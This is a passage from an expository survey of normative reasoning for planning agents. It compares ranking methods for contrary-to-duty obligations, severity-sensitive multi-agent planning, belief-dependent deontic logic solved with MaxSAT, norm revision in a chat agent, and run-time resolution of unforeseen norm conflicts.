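If an agent looks ahead and finds that every useful plan violates a norm, it must also work out what obligations the violation will create. The hospital robot that takes the corridor during the rest hour must report the trip to the nurse on duty. The best plan that violates the norm therefore includes the report as an extra action, and the planner needs a reason to include it.

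Penalties can partly rank the robot's options. Suppose a forbidden trip adds 5 penalty points and failing to report it adds 1 more. A reported trip then totals 5 points and an unreported one 6. As *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) points out, violating both duties brings a higher penalty than violating only the first, whatever positive weights the designer picks. But adding up penalties also allows trade-offs that the hospital may not want. If reporting delays the dose and the delay adds 2 points, the robot won't report the trip. It also prefers one unreported trip (6 points) to two reported ones (10). Raising the second penalty to 100 only moves the threshold, since 22 reported trips (110) are still ranked worse than one unreported trip (105).

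*Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) derives a ranking of actions from the norms rather than from penalties supplied by the designer.

### Norms about programs

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is a logic for reasoning about action. A situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. S₀ is the situation before any action, and do(a, s) is the situation after the agent performs action a in s. A fact that can change takes a situation as its last argument, as in Hungry(jones, s). For each such fact, one axiom specifies exactly which actions make it true or false, and all other actions leave it unchanged. These axioms and a description of S₀ make up a basic action theory, which serves the same purpose as γ and s₀ in classical planning.

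GOLOG is a programming language built on this calculus. Its programs combine single actions:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Perform action α |
| φ? | Continue only if φ is true |
| δ₁ ; δ₂ | Do δ₁, then δ₂ |
| δ₁ + δ₂ | Do either δ₁ or δ₂ |
| πx.δ | Pick some x and do δ with it |

Most programs allow several courses of action, so a program can describe a kind of conduct, which is what norms are usually about. Claßen and Delgrande add three features. Actions can have aspects, as in close(door; {gently}), because a library may forbid slamming a door but not closing it. The program δ₁ × δ₂ allows only what both δ₁ and δ₂ allow, and not-δ allows any single action that δ doesn't.

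They apply negation only to single-action programs, because logicians disagree about what it means to refrain from a sequence. For example, someone forbidden to knock and then enter might comply by knocking and walking away, or might have to avoid both actions.

A norm has the form δ ⇒ γ, which means that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ.

### Ranking a gentle murder

The paper's main example is a well-known puzzle called Forrester's paradox. Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do it gently. (For readers who find this too brutal, the paper offers a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase, but ought to be gentle if it has to move it.) Write m for murdering Jones and g for murdering him gently:

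1. any action ⇒ not-m
2. m ⇒ g

Each rule δ ⇒ γ permits the program not-δ + γ, in which the agent either avoids the condition or does its duty. Rule 1 permits everything except murder, and rule 2 permits everything except a murder that isn't gentle.

The ranking then proceeds in rounds. A rule is exceptional if the agent can't satisfy the rule's condition without breaking one of the remaining rules. Only exceptional rules go on to the next round.

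| Round | Rules in play | What they permit | Exceptional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | Anything but murder | Rule 2, because any murder breaks rule 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Anything but a murder that isn't gentle | None |
| 2 | None | Anything | None |

An action's rank is the number of the first round that permits it. Leaving Jones alone has rank 0, murdering him gently has rank 1, and murdering him in any other way has rank 2.

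The designer did not have to specify that a gentle murder ranks in the middle in severity. An older approach, by the logician John-Jules Meyer and colleagues, marks each kind of violation with its own atom. The designer must then specify which combinations of atoms are worse than others, and ten atoms have 1,024 combinations.

The rules are prima facie obligations. Claßen and Delgrande derive all-things-considered obligations from them by looking at the options an agent has left. Given δ, γ is obligatory if it allows exactly the best-ranked ways of doing δ. If every action is open to Smith, he ought not to murder Jones. If we consider only murders, the best have rank 1, so he ought to be gentle. The two obligations don't conflict because they concern different sets of options.

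Requiring "nothing else" also blocks an odd inference in standard deontic logic, where a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. The implication fails here because burning the letter isn't among the best options.

### Duties that come later in the plan

The robot's report comes after its violation, so the paper has separate conditionals for what an agent ought to do just before or just after an action. Assume that the rest hour lasts for the whole problem. The robot ought never to enter the corridor, and if it enters, it ought to report afterwards. By the same procedure, each pair of consecutive actions gets a rank:

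- 0 if the first action isn't entering the corridor
- 1 if the robot enters the corridor and then reports
- 2 if it enters the corridor and then does anything else

A plan's total is the sum of these ranks. Claßen and Delgrande chose a sum because a bad act can't be undone and each additional one makes matters worse.

| Plan, after taking the dose | Total |
|---|---|
| Corridor, report, ward, hand over | 1 |
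| Corridor, ward, hand over | 2 |
| Corridor, ward, report, hand over | 2 |

The third plan gets no credit for its report, which comes one action too late. If the nurse sits on the ward, the robot can't get a total below 2 and has no reason to report.

Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, fix this by allowing duties of the form "within k steps". With k = 3, counting from the corridor, the third plan also has a total of 1. They concede that counting actions is a crude way to set a deadline, and would like to allow other kinds, such as repairing a neighbour's roof before it rains. In practice, the deadline for a repair duty often runs from an earlier event. Kharraz, in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gives the example of collecting goods within 7 days of receiving a notice, which is second-best to accepting them on the day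 of delivery.

Adding ranks over a whole plan has a side effect when a duty requires the agent to act. In Chisholm's example, the duty to help applies again at every step. An agent that tells its neighbours, helps them, goes home and makes tea therefore gets a total of 2, while one that goes straight home and makes tea gets 1.

### Compiling the ranking away

The ranking so far is a separate calculation, which an ordinary planner can't use. Claßen and Delgrande compile it into the action theory with two numerical facts. The number bad(a, s) is the rank of doing a in situation s, and ideal(s) keeps the running total:

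ideal(S₀) = 0

ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

Despite its name, a higher value of ideal means a less ideal situation. For the murder rules, bad is 0, 1 or 2. Duties about consecutive actions also need memory, so the theory records what kind of action the agent performed last. Claßen and Delgrande prove that the compiled number equals the total rank. A standard planner can then minimise ideal while planning, without doing any deontic reasoning.

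The proof assumes that the ranking is the same in every situation, and the paper ensures this by allowing the rules to depend only on facts that don't change. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a rule that closes the corridor only during the rest hour if the hour can end partway through the plan. The planner also minimises ideal only among plans that reach its goal, so it has no way to give up a goal that it can achieve only by murder. The paper reports no experiments.

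### What the ranking leaves out

The ranks come only from how rules depend on one another, so they don't reflect how serious a violation is. A duty not to kill and a duty not to eat with one's hands are both unconditional, and violating either gives rank 1. For the hospital robot, the corridor and the kitchen get the same rank. Violating two such duties in one action also gives rank 1, so an agent that has decided to eat with its hands has no reason to eat quietly, even if noisy eating is also forbidden.

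If two unconditional rules contradict each other, no action obeys both. Every rule then counts as exceptional in every round, so under the definitions as printed, no action ever receives a rank. The method therefore suits repairs after a violation but not direct conflicts between rules.

The procedure also penalises exceptions. Suppose people ought not to eat with their hands, but ought to do so when eating pizza. Eating pizza with one's hands breaks no rule that applies, but it gets rank 1, so the agent concludes that it had better not eat pizza. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this problem. They borrowed the procedure from reasoning about what is normal, where it makes sense to infer that people don't normally eat pizza.

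Delgrande (2020), in *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, avoids the mistake by ranking outcomes by the sets of rules they violate, ignoring any rule that a more specific one overrides. Eating pizza by hand is then as good as eating soup with a spoon. However, the method does not rank plans.

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, don't use ideality. In their theory, unlocking a door obliges the agent to lock it again, and locking it obliges the agent to notify a manager. Each obligation persists until an action fulfils it. The theory can therefore track the duties that a plan triggers, but an obligation either holds or doesn't, so it gives no way to tell which of two violations is worse. The obligations also have no deadlines, so the agent can put off locking the door forever.

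### Severity levels in a harbour

Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, let the designer say which violations are worse. Their example is a team that guards a harbour with a drone, a helicopter and sometimes a patrol boat:

| Norm | Severity of a violation |
|---|---|
| O₃: Someone must intercept a detected intruder | High |
| O₄: If nobody intercepts it, someone must report it | High |
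| O₂: If the drone isn't monitoring the restricted area, the helicopter must | Medium |
| O₁: The drone must monitor the restricted area | Low |
| O₅: The drone must not reveal its location | Low |

O₂ and O₄ are contrary-to-duty obligations. The norms are consistent, but the available actions can make it impossible to satisfy them all, as with the hospital robot's two routes. Similarly, a drone that intercepts a boat reveals its location, and a helicopter can't intercept and monitor at the same time.

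The designer supplies only a partial order, so norms with the same severity in the table are not ranked against each other. The program compares the violations of two states essentially as Shams and colleagues compared those of two justified plans. For each violation that only the better state contains, the worse state must contain a more severe violation that the better state lacks. This comparison handles repairs automatically, because a state that violates O₃ alone is better than one that violates both O₃ and O₄.

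To turn these comparisons into levels, the program puts every state that has no better state at level 1, removes those states, and repeats the process. In the harbour, with an intruder present, 18 combinations of violations are possible, and they fall into 15 levels. These are some of them:

| Level | What happens | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patrol boat intercepts and the drone monitors | None |
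| 3 | The drone intercepts and the helicopter monitors | O₁, O₅ |
| 4 | The helicopter intercepts and nobody monitors | O₁, O₂ |
| 6 | The drone monitors, and someone reports the intruder but nobody intercepts it | O₃ |
| 15 | Nobody monitors, intercepts or reports, and the drone reveals its location | All five |

If the drone is the only guard that can intercept the intruder, it should do so and give away its position while the helicopter monitors. This violates two norms, whereas leaving the intruder alone and reporting it violates only one, but a more severe one.

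### A team that can't see everything

Guards in a harbour may fail to spot a boat or fail to stop it, so the team can end up in violation without choosing to. A planner has to prepare for such cases. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a small example in which an agent ought to reach a checkpoint but may slip towards a playground. If it slips, it ought to return to the start. The researchers check this second duty by forcing the agent to make the wrong move and testing what it ought to do from there.

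Gasparini and colleagues use a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and every step brings a reward. If the process is partially observable, the agent gets only clues about the state, such as a glimpse of a boat. If it is also decentralised, several agents act at the same time and each has only its own clues, so the helicopter may have seen an intruder that the drone has missed.

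Because nobody knows which state an action will lead to, the team needs a joint policy rather than an ordinary plan. A joint policy specifies what each agent does after every sequence of actions and observations it might have, and it can include random choices. For example, a drone that sees one intruder might usually keep monitoring, on the assumption that the helicopter will intercept. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

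The obvious reward would be minus the level of each state. Gasparini and colleagues show why this fails with three short histories:

| History | Levels of its states | Sum | Order by sum | Order by worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | Best | Worst |
| h₂ | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | Middle | Middle |
| h₃ | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | Worst | Best |

The sum favours h₁, although it is the only history that reaches level 6. They want the order in the last column, where the team first minimises the time it spends at the worst level, then at the next worst, and so on. If L is the worst level, a state at level r brings the reward

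−ε^(L − r),

where ε is a positive quantity so small that no number of ε's adds up to 1. With L = 6, the totals are −1 − 2ε⁵ for h₁, −2ε² − ε⁵ for h₂ and −ε² − 2ε³ for h₃. Any difference in an earlier power of ε outweighs all differences in later ones, so h₃ wins.

The argument for this strictness comes from law and security. Criminal codes separate felonies from misdemeanours, and under secrecy classifications, leaking one secret document is worse than leaking any number of restricted ones. An agent also rarely knows in advance what sanction it would face, but it may well know which of two violations is worse.

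The strictness is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the reward favours a policy that spends every step at the second-worst level over one that complies fully except for a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the worst level.

### How the solver searches

Even finding a policy that is guaranteed to be nearly optimal is intractable for this kind of problem, so Gasparini and colleagues give up on guarantees. They adapt an existing algorithm, point-based policy generation, which works backwards from the last step:

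1. Use a rule of thumb to guess which situations the team is likely to be in at this step.
2. For each possible joint action, build a candidate policy that continues with the policies already found for later steps.
3. Improve one agent's choices by linear programming while the other agents' choices stay fixed, then move on to the next agent, until nothing improves.
4. Keep the best few candidates (two in the experiments) and go back one step.

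They change two parts of it, the first of which is the linear programming. A "magnitude" version replaces ε with a small ordinary number and solves one large problem. A "greedy" version starts with the worst level and moves to the next only if it can reduce the expected time at the current level to practically zero.

The other change is to the rule of thumb, which in its standard version samples the states that a well-coordinated team would reach. The new version, called most-critical-states, keeps only those likely to lead to severe violations, so the solver's effort goes into avoiding those violations.

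### What the experiments measured

The tests use a simulated harbour. In each of 20 steps, a boat outside the restricted area enters it with probability 0.11, and one inside leaves with probability 0.3. An agent spots a boat in its own area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it is monitoring. Intercepting and reporting each take two steps and succeed with probability 0.8. Gasparini and colleagues ran every combination 20 times. Average run times, in seconds, were:

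| Team | Magnitude, standard | Magnitude, critical states | Greedy, standard | Greedy, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 3 intruders | 32 | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| 3 agents, 2 intruders | 185 | 147 | 112 | 80 |
| 3 agents, 3 intruders | 7,609 | 5,376 | 4,985 | 3,236 |

Together, the two changes cut the run time by more than half for the larger team. For two agents facing three intruders, the greedy version made no significant difference. Gasparini and colleagues think this is because the team is too small to rule out the worst outcomes, so the solver can't discard many policies early.

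Judging by the published averages, the choice of rule of thumb seems to affect the quality of the policies, although the paper reports no significant difference. For three agents and two intruders, the magnitude version scored −3.68 × 10⁻²⁰ with the standard rule of thumb and −2.69 × 10⁻²⁰ with critical states, a gap of more than 100 standard deviations. With three intruders, critical states did slightly worse, so the effect is not always in the same direction.

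All the planned policies did far better than random ones, which scored between −0.24 and −0.91. The gap is presumably so large because random teams sometimes reach the worst level, level 15, and planned teams almost never do. Avoiding that level is easy, since a drone that monitors all the time never violates O₁ and so keeps the team out of it.

The results show that the solver is faster than its own variants. No experiment compares the severity levels with an ordinary sum of penalties, so the results don't show how often the levels change a team's actions.

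### One grave violation or several slight ones

Both designs can go wrong when violations repeat. Suppose the two murder rules also protect Brown, and Smith must choose between murdering one man brutally and two men gently. Most people would say one murder is less bad than two.

| Method | One brutal murder | Two gentle murders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ideality ranks | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Tie |
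| Worst state first | One step at the worst level | Two steps at the level above it | Two gentle murders |
| Gravest norm first | One murder, one failure to be gentle | Two murders | One brutal murder |

The second row follows from Gasparini and colleagues' reward, which would even rank a hundred gentle murders as better than a single brutal one. Ranking murder as more severe than roughness doesn't help, because a state that violates both norms is still worse than one that violates only the norm against murder, and the reward compares the worst states first. In the harbour, a team would rather let an intruder roam for all 20 steps and keep reporting it than leave it unreported for one step.

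The third row uses an alternative that Gasparini and colleagues discuss but don't adopt. It ranks the norms instead of the states and counts the violations at each level, starting with the gravest. They considered it because of another oddity in their own reward, which penalizes two unrelated violations more when they happen at the same moment than when one follows the other. They hesitate because they don't see how the alternative would make violating a norm and neglecting the repair worse than the violation alone. But it seems to do so, since a brutal murder counts as one murder and one failure to be gentle, which is worse than one murder alone.

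Ranking the norms still means that no number of slight violations outweighs a grave one. This makes sense for levels that are far apart, such as murder and bad table manners, but less sense for neighbouring levels, since leaking ten thousand restricted documents could easily do more harm than leaking one secret document. Gasparini and colleagues suggest letting designers compare sets of norms, so that violating O₂ and O₃ together could count as worse than violating O₁, but they leave open how to do this without creating cycles.

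Delgrande's simpler proposal is to give each rule a rank and a weight within that rank. Killing would rank above any breach of etiquette. Among breaches of etiquette, the weights would add up, so insulting the host's wine (4 points) would be worse than eating with one's hands and leaving one's napkin on the table (1 point each), but not worse than five 1-point lapses. The designer again has to set weights, but only among violations of a similar kind.

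### What each order costs to compute

The ideality ranking takes little computation. With 20 rules, it needs at most 210 checks of whether a rule is exceptional, and the designer runs them once, before planning starts. Each check can be hard in principle, but for simple rules it is an ordinary satisfiability test. During planning, the ranking only adds one more number for the planner to minimise.

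Severity levels require comparing pairs of states, or pairs of combinations of violated norms if there are fewer combinations than states. Twenty norms have about a million combinations, which make up to a trillion pairs, although many combinations can't occur and the program can skip some comparisons.

The fastest solver needed 54 minutes for three agents and three intruders, mostly because the agents had to work as a team under uncertainty. A single agent that knows the state of the world and the effects of its actions could count the violations at each severity level along a plan and minimise the most severe first, using the same priority levels in answer set programming that the traffic agent uses for time and penalty points.

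## Choosing with uncertain facts and changing norms

Apart from the harbour guards, who had to act on glimpses of boats, the agents so far have mostly known the relevant facts, and their norms have stayed the same. A self-driving car can't count on either. Suppose an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, so the car ought to move right. It ought not to if there is a cyclist on that side, but it can't tell whether there is one.

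The example comes from *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, which Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni published in October 2026. ("Doxastic" means "concerning beliefs".) Their agent looks for the lowest total penalty, like an agent with penalty points, but it calculates the total from its beliefs.

### Norms that depend on beliefs

Write e for an emergency vehicle approaching, c for a cyclist on the right and r for moving right. The designer gives the car two conditional norms:

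- O(r | e): moving right is obligatory if an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- F(r | c): moving right is forbidden if there is a cyclist.

When both conditions are true, factual detachment makes moving right both obligatory and forbidden. Standard deontic logic can't represent such a dilemma without contradiction, so Engesser and Ciabattoni start from a weaker logic that can. They also allow norms about single items such as r but not about combinations such as "the corridor or the kitchen". Leaving beliefs aside, reasoning in their logic then amounts to ordinary propositional reasoning.

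A norm's condition can refer to an agent's beliefs. Bc means that the car believes there is a cyclist, and B̂c means that it considers one possible. A car that is unsure whether there is a cyclist may move right under F(r | Bc), but not under F(r | B̂c). An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and it always knows what it believes, but its beliefs can be false.

### A certain violation or the risk of a worse one

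A decision problem in this framework is a tuple (Σ, 𝒯, ℱ, 𝒟, χ, N, v):

- Σ is the finite set of relevant statements, including norms and beliefs.
- 𝒯 and ℱ contain the statements that are true and false whatever the agent decides.
- 𝒟 contains the statements that the agent itself makes true or false.
- χ is a constraint that rules out impossible combinations of these.
- N is the set of norms, and v(n) is the weight of norm n, a positive whole number.

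A decision is a subset of 𝒟 that satisfies χ. Its objective cost is the total weight of the norms it violates, given the actual facts. Its subjective cost is the highest such total across the situations compatible with the agent's beliefs, and this is the only one of the two costs that the agent can minimise.

In the car's case, 𝒟 contains only r. The norm about emergency vehicles has weight 1 and the norm about cyclists has weight 2. The car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has no belief either way about a cyclist.

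| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Subjective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car therefore stays where it is, which is certain to cause a violation of weight 1 but avoids the risk of one of weight 2. This is also the best decision given the facts if there is a cyclist, but if there isn't, the car has blocked an ambulance unnecessarily.

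Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case because assuming the best would be unrealistic, and taking the average would be unjustified when some situations may be more likely than others. The objection to averaging is a good reason not to treat all situations as equally likely, but a weaker reason to ignore probabilities the agent has. If the chance of a cyclist is p, moving right has an expected cost of 2p, which is less than the cost of 1 for staying put whenever p is below one half. Under the worst-case rule, the car would stay put even if it estimated the chance at one in a hundred.

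Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, instead uses averages, so that an agent ought to perform the action with the highest expected value. The definition currently assigns equal probability to every situation the agent considers possible. In the main example, a well-known puzzle, flood water is rising and rescuers don't know whether ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. The average number saved is 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

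The worst-case rule leads to the same choice, since blocking a shaft may save nobody. The two rules would lead to different choices if blocking neither shaft killed six miners. Four miners would then be certain to survive, which is more than in the worst case of blocking a shaft but fewer than the average of five. In the car's case, moving right has an average cost of 1, the same as staying put, so equal probabilities don't determine which the car should choose.

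### What the weights can express

The framework can handle the hospital robot's original conflict. Suppose the duty to deliver the dose has a weight of 3, the kitchen rule 2 and the corridor rule 1, and χ requires any delivery to use one of the two routes. The robot takes the corridor because that violates a norm of weight 1, compared with 2 for using the kitchen and 3 for staying put. As in BOID, the designer has to supply the fact that there are only two routes.

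Weights also cover contrary-to-duty obligations, because neglecting a repair adds its own penalty, as with the unreported corridor trip. Other comparisons depend on the numbers. In Chisholm's puzzle about Jones and his neighbours, a weight of 2 for helping and 1 for each of the two norms about telling gives these costs:

| Jones's decision | Cost |
|---|---|
| Helps and tells them | 0 |
| Helps without telling them | 1 |
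| Stays at home and doesn't tell them | 2 |
| Stays at home but tells them he is coming | 3 |

Dyadic deontic logic needed this order for the same sentences. But if helping has weight 1 and telling them has weight 2, Jones stays at home if his phone is broken, because turning up unannounced would be a worse violation than not helping.

Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest handling exceptions the same way, by giving the more specific norm a higher weight. In the cottage example, a ban on fences could have weight 1 and the duty to put one up near a cliff weight 2. The owner of a cottage by a cliff then correctly builds a fence but still receives a penalty of 1, although the fence violates nothing. An owner choosing where to build might avoid the cliff to escape this penalty, which is the same mistake as avoiding pizza because people eat it with their hands.

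### When the two optima coincide

The best decision given the agent's beliefs is also the best given the facts if the problem is local and truthful. In a local problem, the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists and whether anything a norm requires is true, except where the agent decides these matters itself. The conditions of the norms must also refer only to the agent's own beliefs. In a truthful problem, the agent may be ignorant of some things outside its control, but it has no false beliefs about such things.

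To make the car's problem local, Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite its norms:

- O(r | Be ∧ ¬B̂c): move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and have ruled out a cyclist.
- F(r | B̂c): don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

The unsure car now violates a norm by moving right and violates nothing by staying put, whether or not there is a cyclist. The norms' conditions can't both be true, so the norms never conflict and their relative weights no longer matter.

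This is a sensible way to write rules that an agent can follow, but the two optima now agree because the norms have changed. The car makes the same decision as before, and the ambulance is still stuck behind it. The agreement also doesn't protect a cyclist from a car that wrongly believes the road is clear. That car moves right and violates neither rewritten norm, even objectively, because both depend only on its beliefs. The theorem's truthfulness condition excludes this case, but it can still happen on the road.

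### Finding the best decision with MaxSAT

For local problems, existing software can find the best decision. A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a set of logical clauses. In weighted partial MaxSAT, some clauses are hard and the others are soft, and each soft clause has a weight. The solver must satisfy every hard clause while minimising the total weight of the soft clauses that are false.

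The translation has three steps:

1. Use the decision atoms as variables and make χ a hard constraint.
2. For each norm n, write down the formula for violating it and replace every fixed belief with "true" or "false", which leaves a formula about the decision alone.
3. Add a variable zₙ and a hard constraint that makes it true exactly when that formula is, then add the soft clause ¬zₙ with weight v(n).

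For the car with the rewritten norms, the first norm's formula becomes "false" because the car hasn't ruled out a cyclist, and the second's becomes r. Setting r to false satisfies every clause, so the car stays put.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the translation is correct and takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting MaxSAT problem can still take exponential time. They haven't implemented the translation yet, and it doesn't cover the original version of the car example, in which the norms depend on whether there really is a cyclist. They aim to extend the method to such problems next.

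### One decision or a whole plan

The framework covers single decisions. It has no sequence of states and no preconditions or effects, so the agent decides everything in 𝒟 at once. The car's beliefs about cyclists are a fixed part of the problem, so it can't decide to slow down, check for cyclists and then choose.

A designer could probably fit a short plan into the framework by numbering its steps. "Enter the corridor at step 2" would become a decision atom, and χ would enforce the preconditions. But the agent would still commit to all the steps in advance. Also, because χ may refer only to matters under the agent's control, the effects of an action couldn't depend on an uncertain fact.

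Planning under uncertainty normally requires a policy, like the one for the harbour guards. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) compute policies for agents that consider several moral theories at once. One of their examples adds probabilities to the case of Hal, the diabetic who could take Carla's insulin. Hal's next supply is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour without insulin. If he takes Carla's, the probabilities are 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

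If each death counts as −10, the expected values of Hal's options are:

- Take the insulin now: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5
- Wait an hour, then take it if he is still alive: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8
- Wait both hours: 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0.6 × (−10) = −8.4

A utilitarian would therefore take the insulin immediately, while a theory that forbids stealing would object. Kolker and colleagues imagine looking back from each possible outcome, rather than adding the theories' verdicts together. An outcome counts against a policy if it violates a theory that some outcome of another policy would not have violated, and if the first policy was also more likely than the other to violate that theory. The agent picks the policy least likely to end in such an outcome.

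In the simplest example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret giving up that chance. If it does the research and fails, it has nothing to regret, because it took a reasonable risk. Under a worst-case rule, the research has no advantage, since either choice may save nobody. However, the method needs probabilities, and it uses moral theories instead of conditional norms that come into force as the agent acts.

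### Norms that arrive one at a time

Norms can also change while the agents are running. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes organisations that relax, strengthen or otherwise alter their norms during this time. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) points out that a plan that complied at the start may then stop complying partway through. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* proposes replanning for the disaster planner, which would then take any new norms into account.

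However, people usually add to their earlier norms rather than issue a complete new set, and they leave others to work out what still applies. Olson and colleagues (May 2026) give the example of Karli, who tells an agent not to share her medical records. After getting married, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. When she has children, she says it must tell them about her health conditions.

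The agent stores each instruction with its context, the behaviour it covers, the time, and an evaluation of obligatory, optional or impermissible. Two instructions with incompatible evaluations conflict where their contexts overlap, in one of three ways:

- In a direct conflict, they cover the same behaviour.
- In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other, as telling the husband about prescriptions is a special case of sharing medical records.
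- In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours overlap but neither is a special case of the other. For example, sharing records may upset Karli's husband, whom she has asked the agent not to upset.

The agent resolves a conflict between a prohibition and a permission as follows:

| Type of conflict | Scope of the prohibition | Which one applies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Same as the permission | The later one |
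| Indirect | Broader than the permission | The later one |
| Indirect | Narrower than the permission | The prohibition, whichever came first |
| Intersecting | Partly overlaps the permission | The prohibition, whichever came first |

These rules favour caution. A new general ban cancels every earlier permission that falls within it, but a new general permission doesn't cancel an earlier specific ban. If Karli has forbidden the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and a year later says it may share her medical records, it still won't tell him. To lift the ban, she would have to give a permission that mentions both her husband and the prescriptions.

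If no instruction applies, the agent uses a default. Olson and colleagues recommend a default that forbids anything Karli hasn't permitted when the matter is sensitive, such as sharing information, and permits anything she hasn't forbidden when it is harmless, such as walking. Their earlier system, described in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024), had no default. It also inferred less from permissions, because it followed standard possible-worlds semantics, in which permission to do something isn't permission to do it in every possible way. In the new system, permission to share medical records covers sharing any of them with anyone, unless a prohibition applies.

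### Plans that check for permission

The agent uses these conclusions as preconditions. A plan to reveal something about Karli can start only if the agent can prove that she currently considers revealing it permissible. The agent works this out when it needs to, so nobody has to rewrite the plan when Karli changes her mind. A longer plan would need this check before every sensitive step, in case she changed her mind partway through.

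Olson and colleagues tested this with SocialBot, a chat agent that learns what people like and answers questions about them. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, asks the bot not to tell Socrates about his taste in drinks, and then allows it to reveal his views on juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot replies that it can't say.

SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers wrote both the dialogues and the expected answers, and all the dialogues concern the same kind of action, so the result mainly shows that the program follows its rules, not that people would agree with them. Plato mentioned juice last, and he may well have meant to let Socrates know about it.

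The program converts "obligatory" and "optional" into "permitted" because norms only restrict what the agent does and never prompt it to act. If Karli tells the agent to inform her children about her health and later forbids sharing her records, the ban cancels the permission to tell them, and the agent doesn't detect that it is now neglecting the earlier duty.

Some conflicts disappear. Suppose Karli says the agent must remind her to take her pills, and later says it doesn't have to. These instructions conflict by the paper's definition, but both become permissions, so the second changes nothing. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't handle this case. If two obligations conflict, the agent may fulfil either or neither.

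The hospital robot's duty to deliver the dose would become a permission, and the corridor and kitchen rules would block both routes. The robot would therefore stay where it is and find no violation. Guard rails work well for privacy because saying nothing is usually safe, but an agent can't use them to choose between violations when doing nothing is also a violation.

### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

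An agent may also meet a conflict for which its designers set no weights or priorities. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) ask what an agent would need to know to resolve such a conflict while running. They distinguish three kinds of conflict. In the first, norms contradict each other outright. In the second, like the hospital robot's, the norms are compatible but no available action can satisfy them all. The third, like the car's, arises from uncertainty. Designers can often remove outright contradictions beforehand. The other two kinds depend on the situation, so the agent has to recognise that a conflict is new, identify its kind, look for relevant information, compare possible responses, and check whether the chosen one works.

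Their examples involve an uncrewed naval ship. In one, the ship has urgent orders to return to base when it discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. It has enough fuel to search only about half of the area where the sailor may be. An agent that weighs the rescue against the order can achieve a reasonable balance over 1,000 simulated runs, but in some runs it spots the sailor and then returns to base without rescuing them. Most people would find this unacceptable. A different policy gives up the search when fuel runs low, but always continues the rescue if it has found the sailor. It does almost as well at both saving the sailor and following the order.

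A designer who had thought of this case could add a heavily weighted duty to rescue anyone the ship has spotted, but Jones and colleagues are concerned with cases the designer hasn't thought of. In another example, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can reach only one. All four duties come from the same norm, so ranking the norms doesn't help. The agent can instead estimate how much ransom each rescue would save, allowing for the chance of arriving too late. In the simulations, this saved more ransom than going to the nearest ship or to the most valuable one, which is unsurprising because the method is designed to save ransom.

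In a third case, the ship has to choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an unidentified drifting object before it floats away. It could send an aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deal with the pirates and inspect the object later. A planner would find this solution too, unless its model allowed the drone to mark only lifeboats.

From these cases, Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge:

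| Knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Constraints and ways to interpret them | Four equal duties can be treated as amounts of ransom to save |
| Detailed preferences | Abandoning the search is acceptable before the ship spots the sailor, but not afterwards |
| Possible uses of actions | A drone that tracks lifeboats can also mark a drifting object |
| An up-to-date model of the situation | Some merchant ships now have water cannons and can defend themselves |
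| The quality of information | A memo from command about the cannons is more reliable than a social media post |
| The structure of the conflict | The four duties are instances of one norm |
| The usefulness of a response | The beacon helps because the conflict is over time |

They compared ten earlier works with this list, and none fully covered all seven kinds. They don't claim the list is sufficient, and they relied on their own judgement of what people would expect rather than asking anyone. They have not built an agent with all this knowledge. In the simulations, they wrote the competing strategies themselves.

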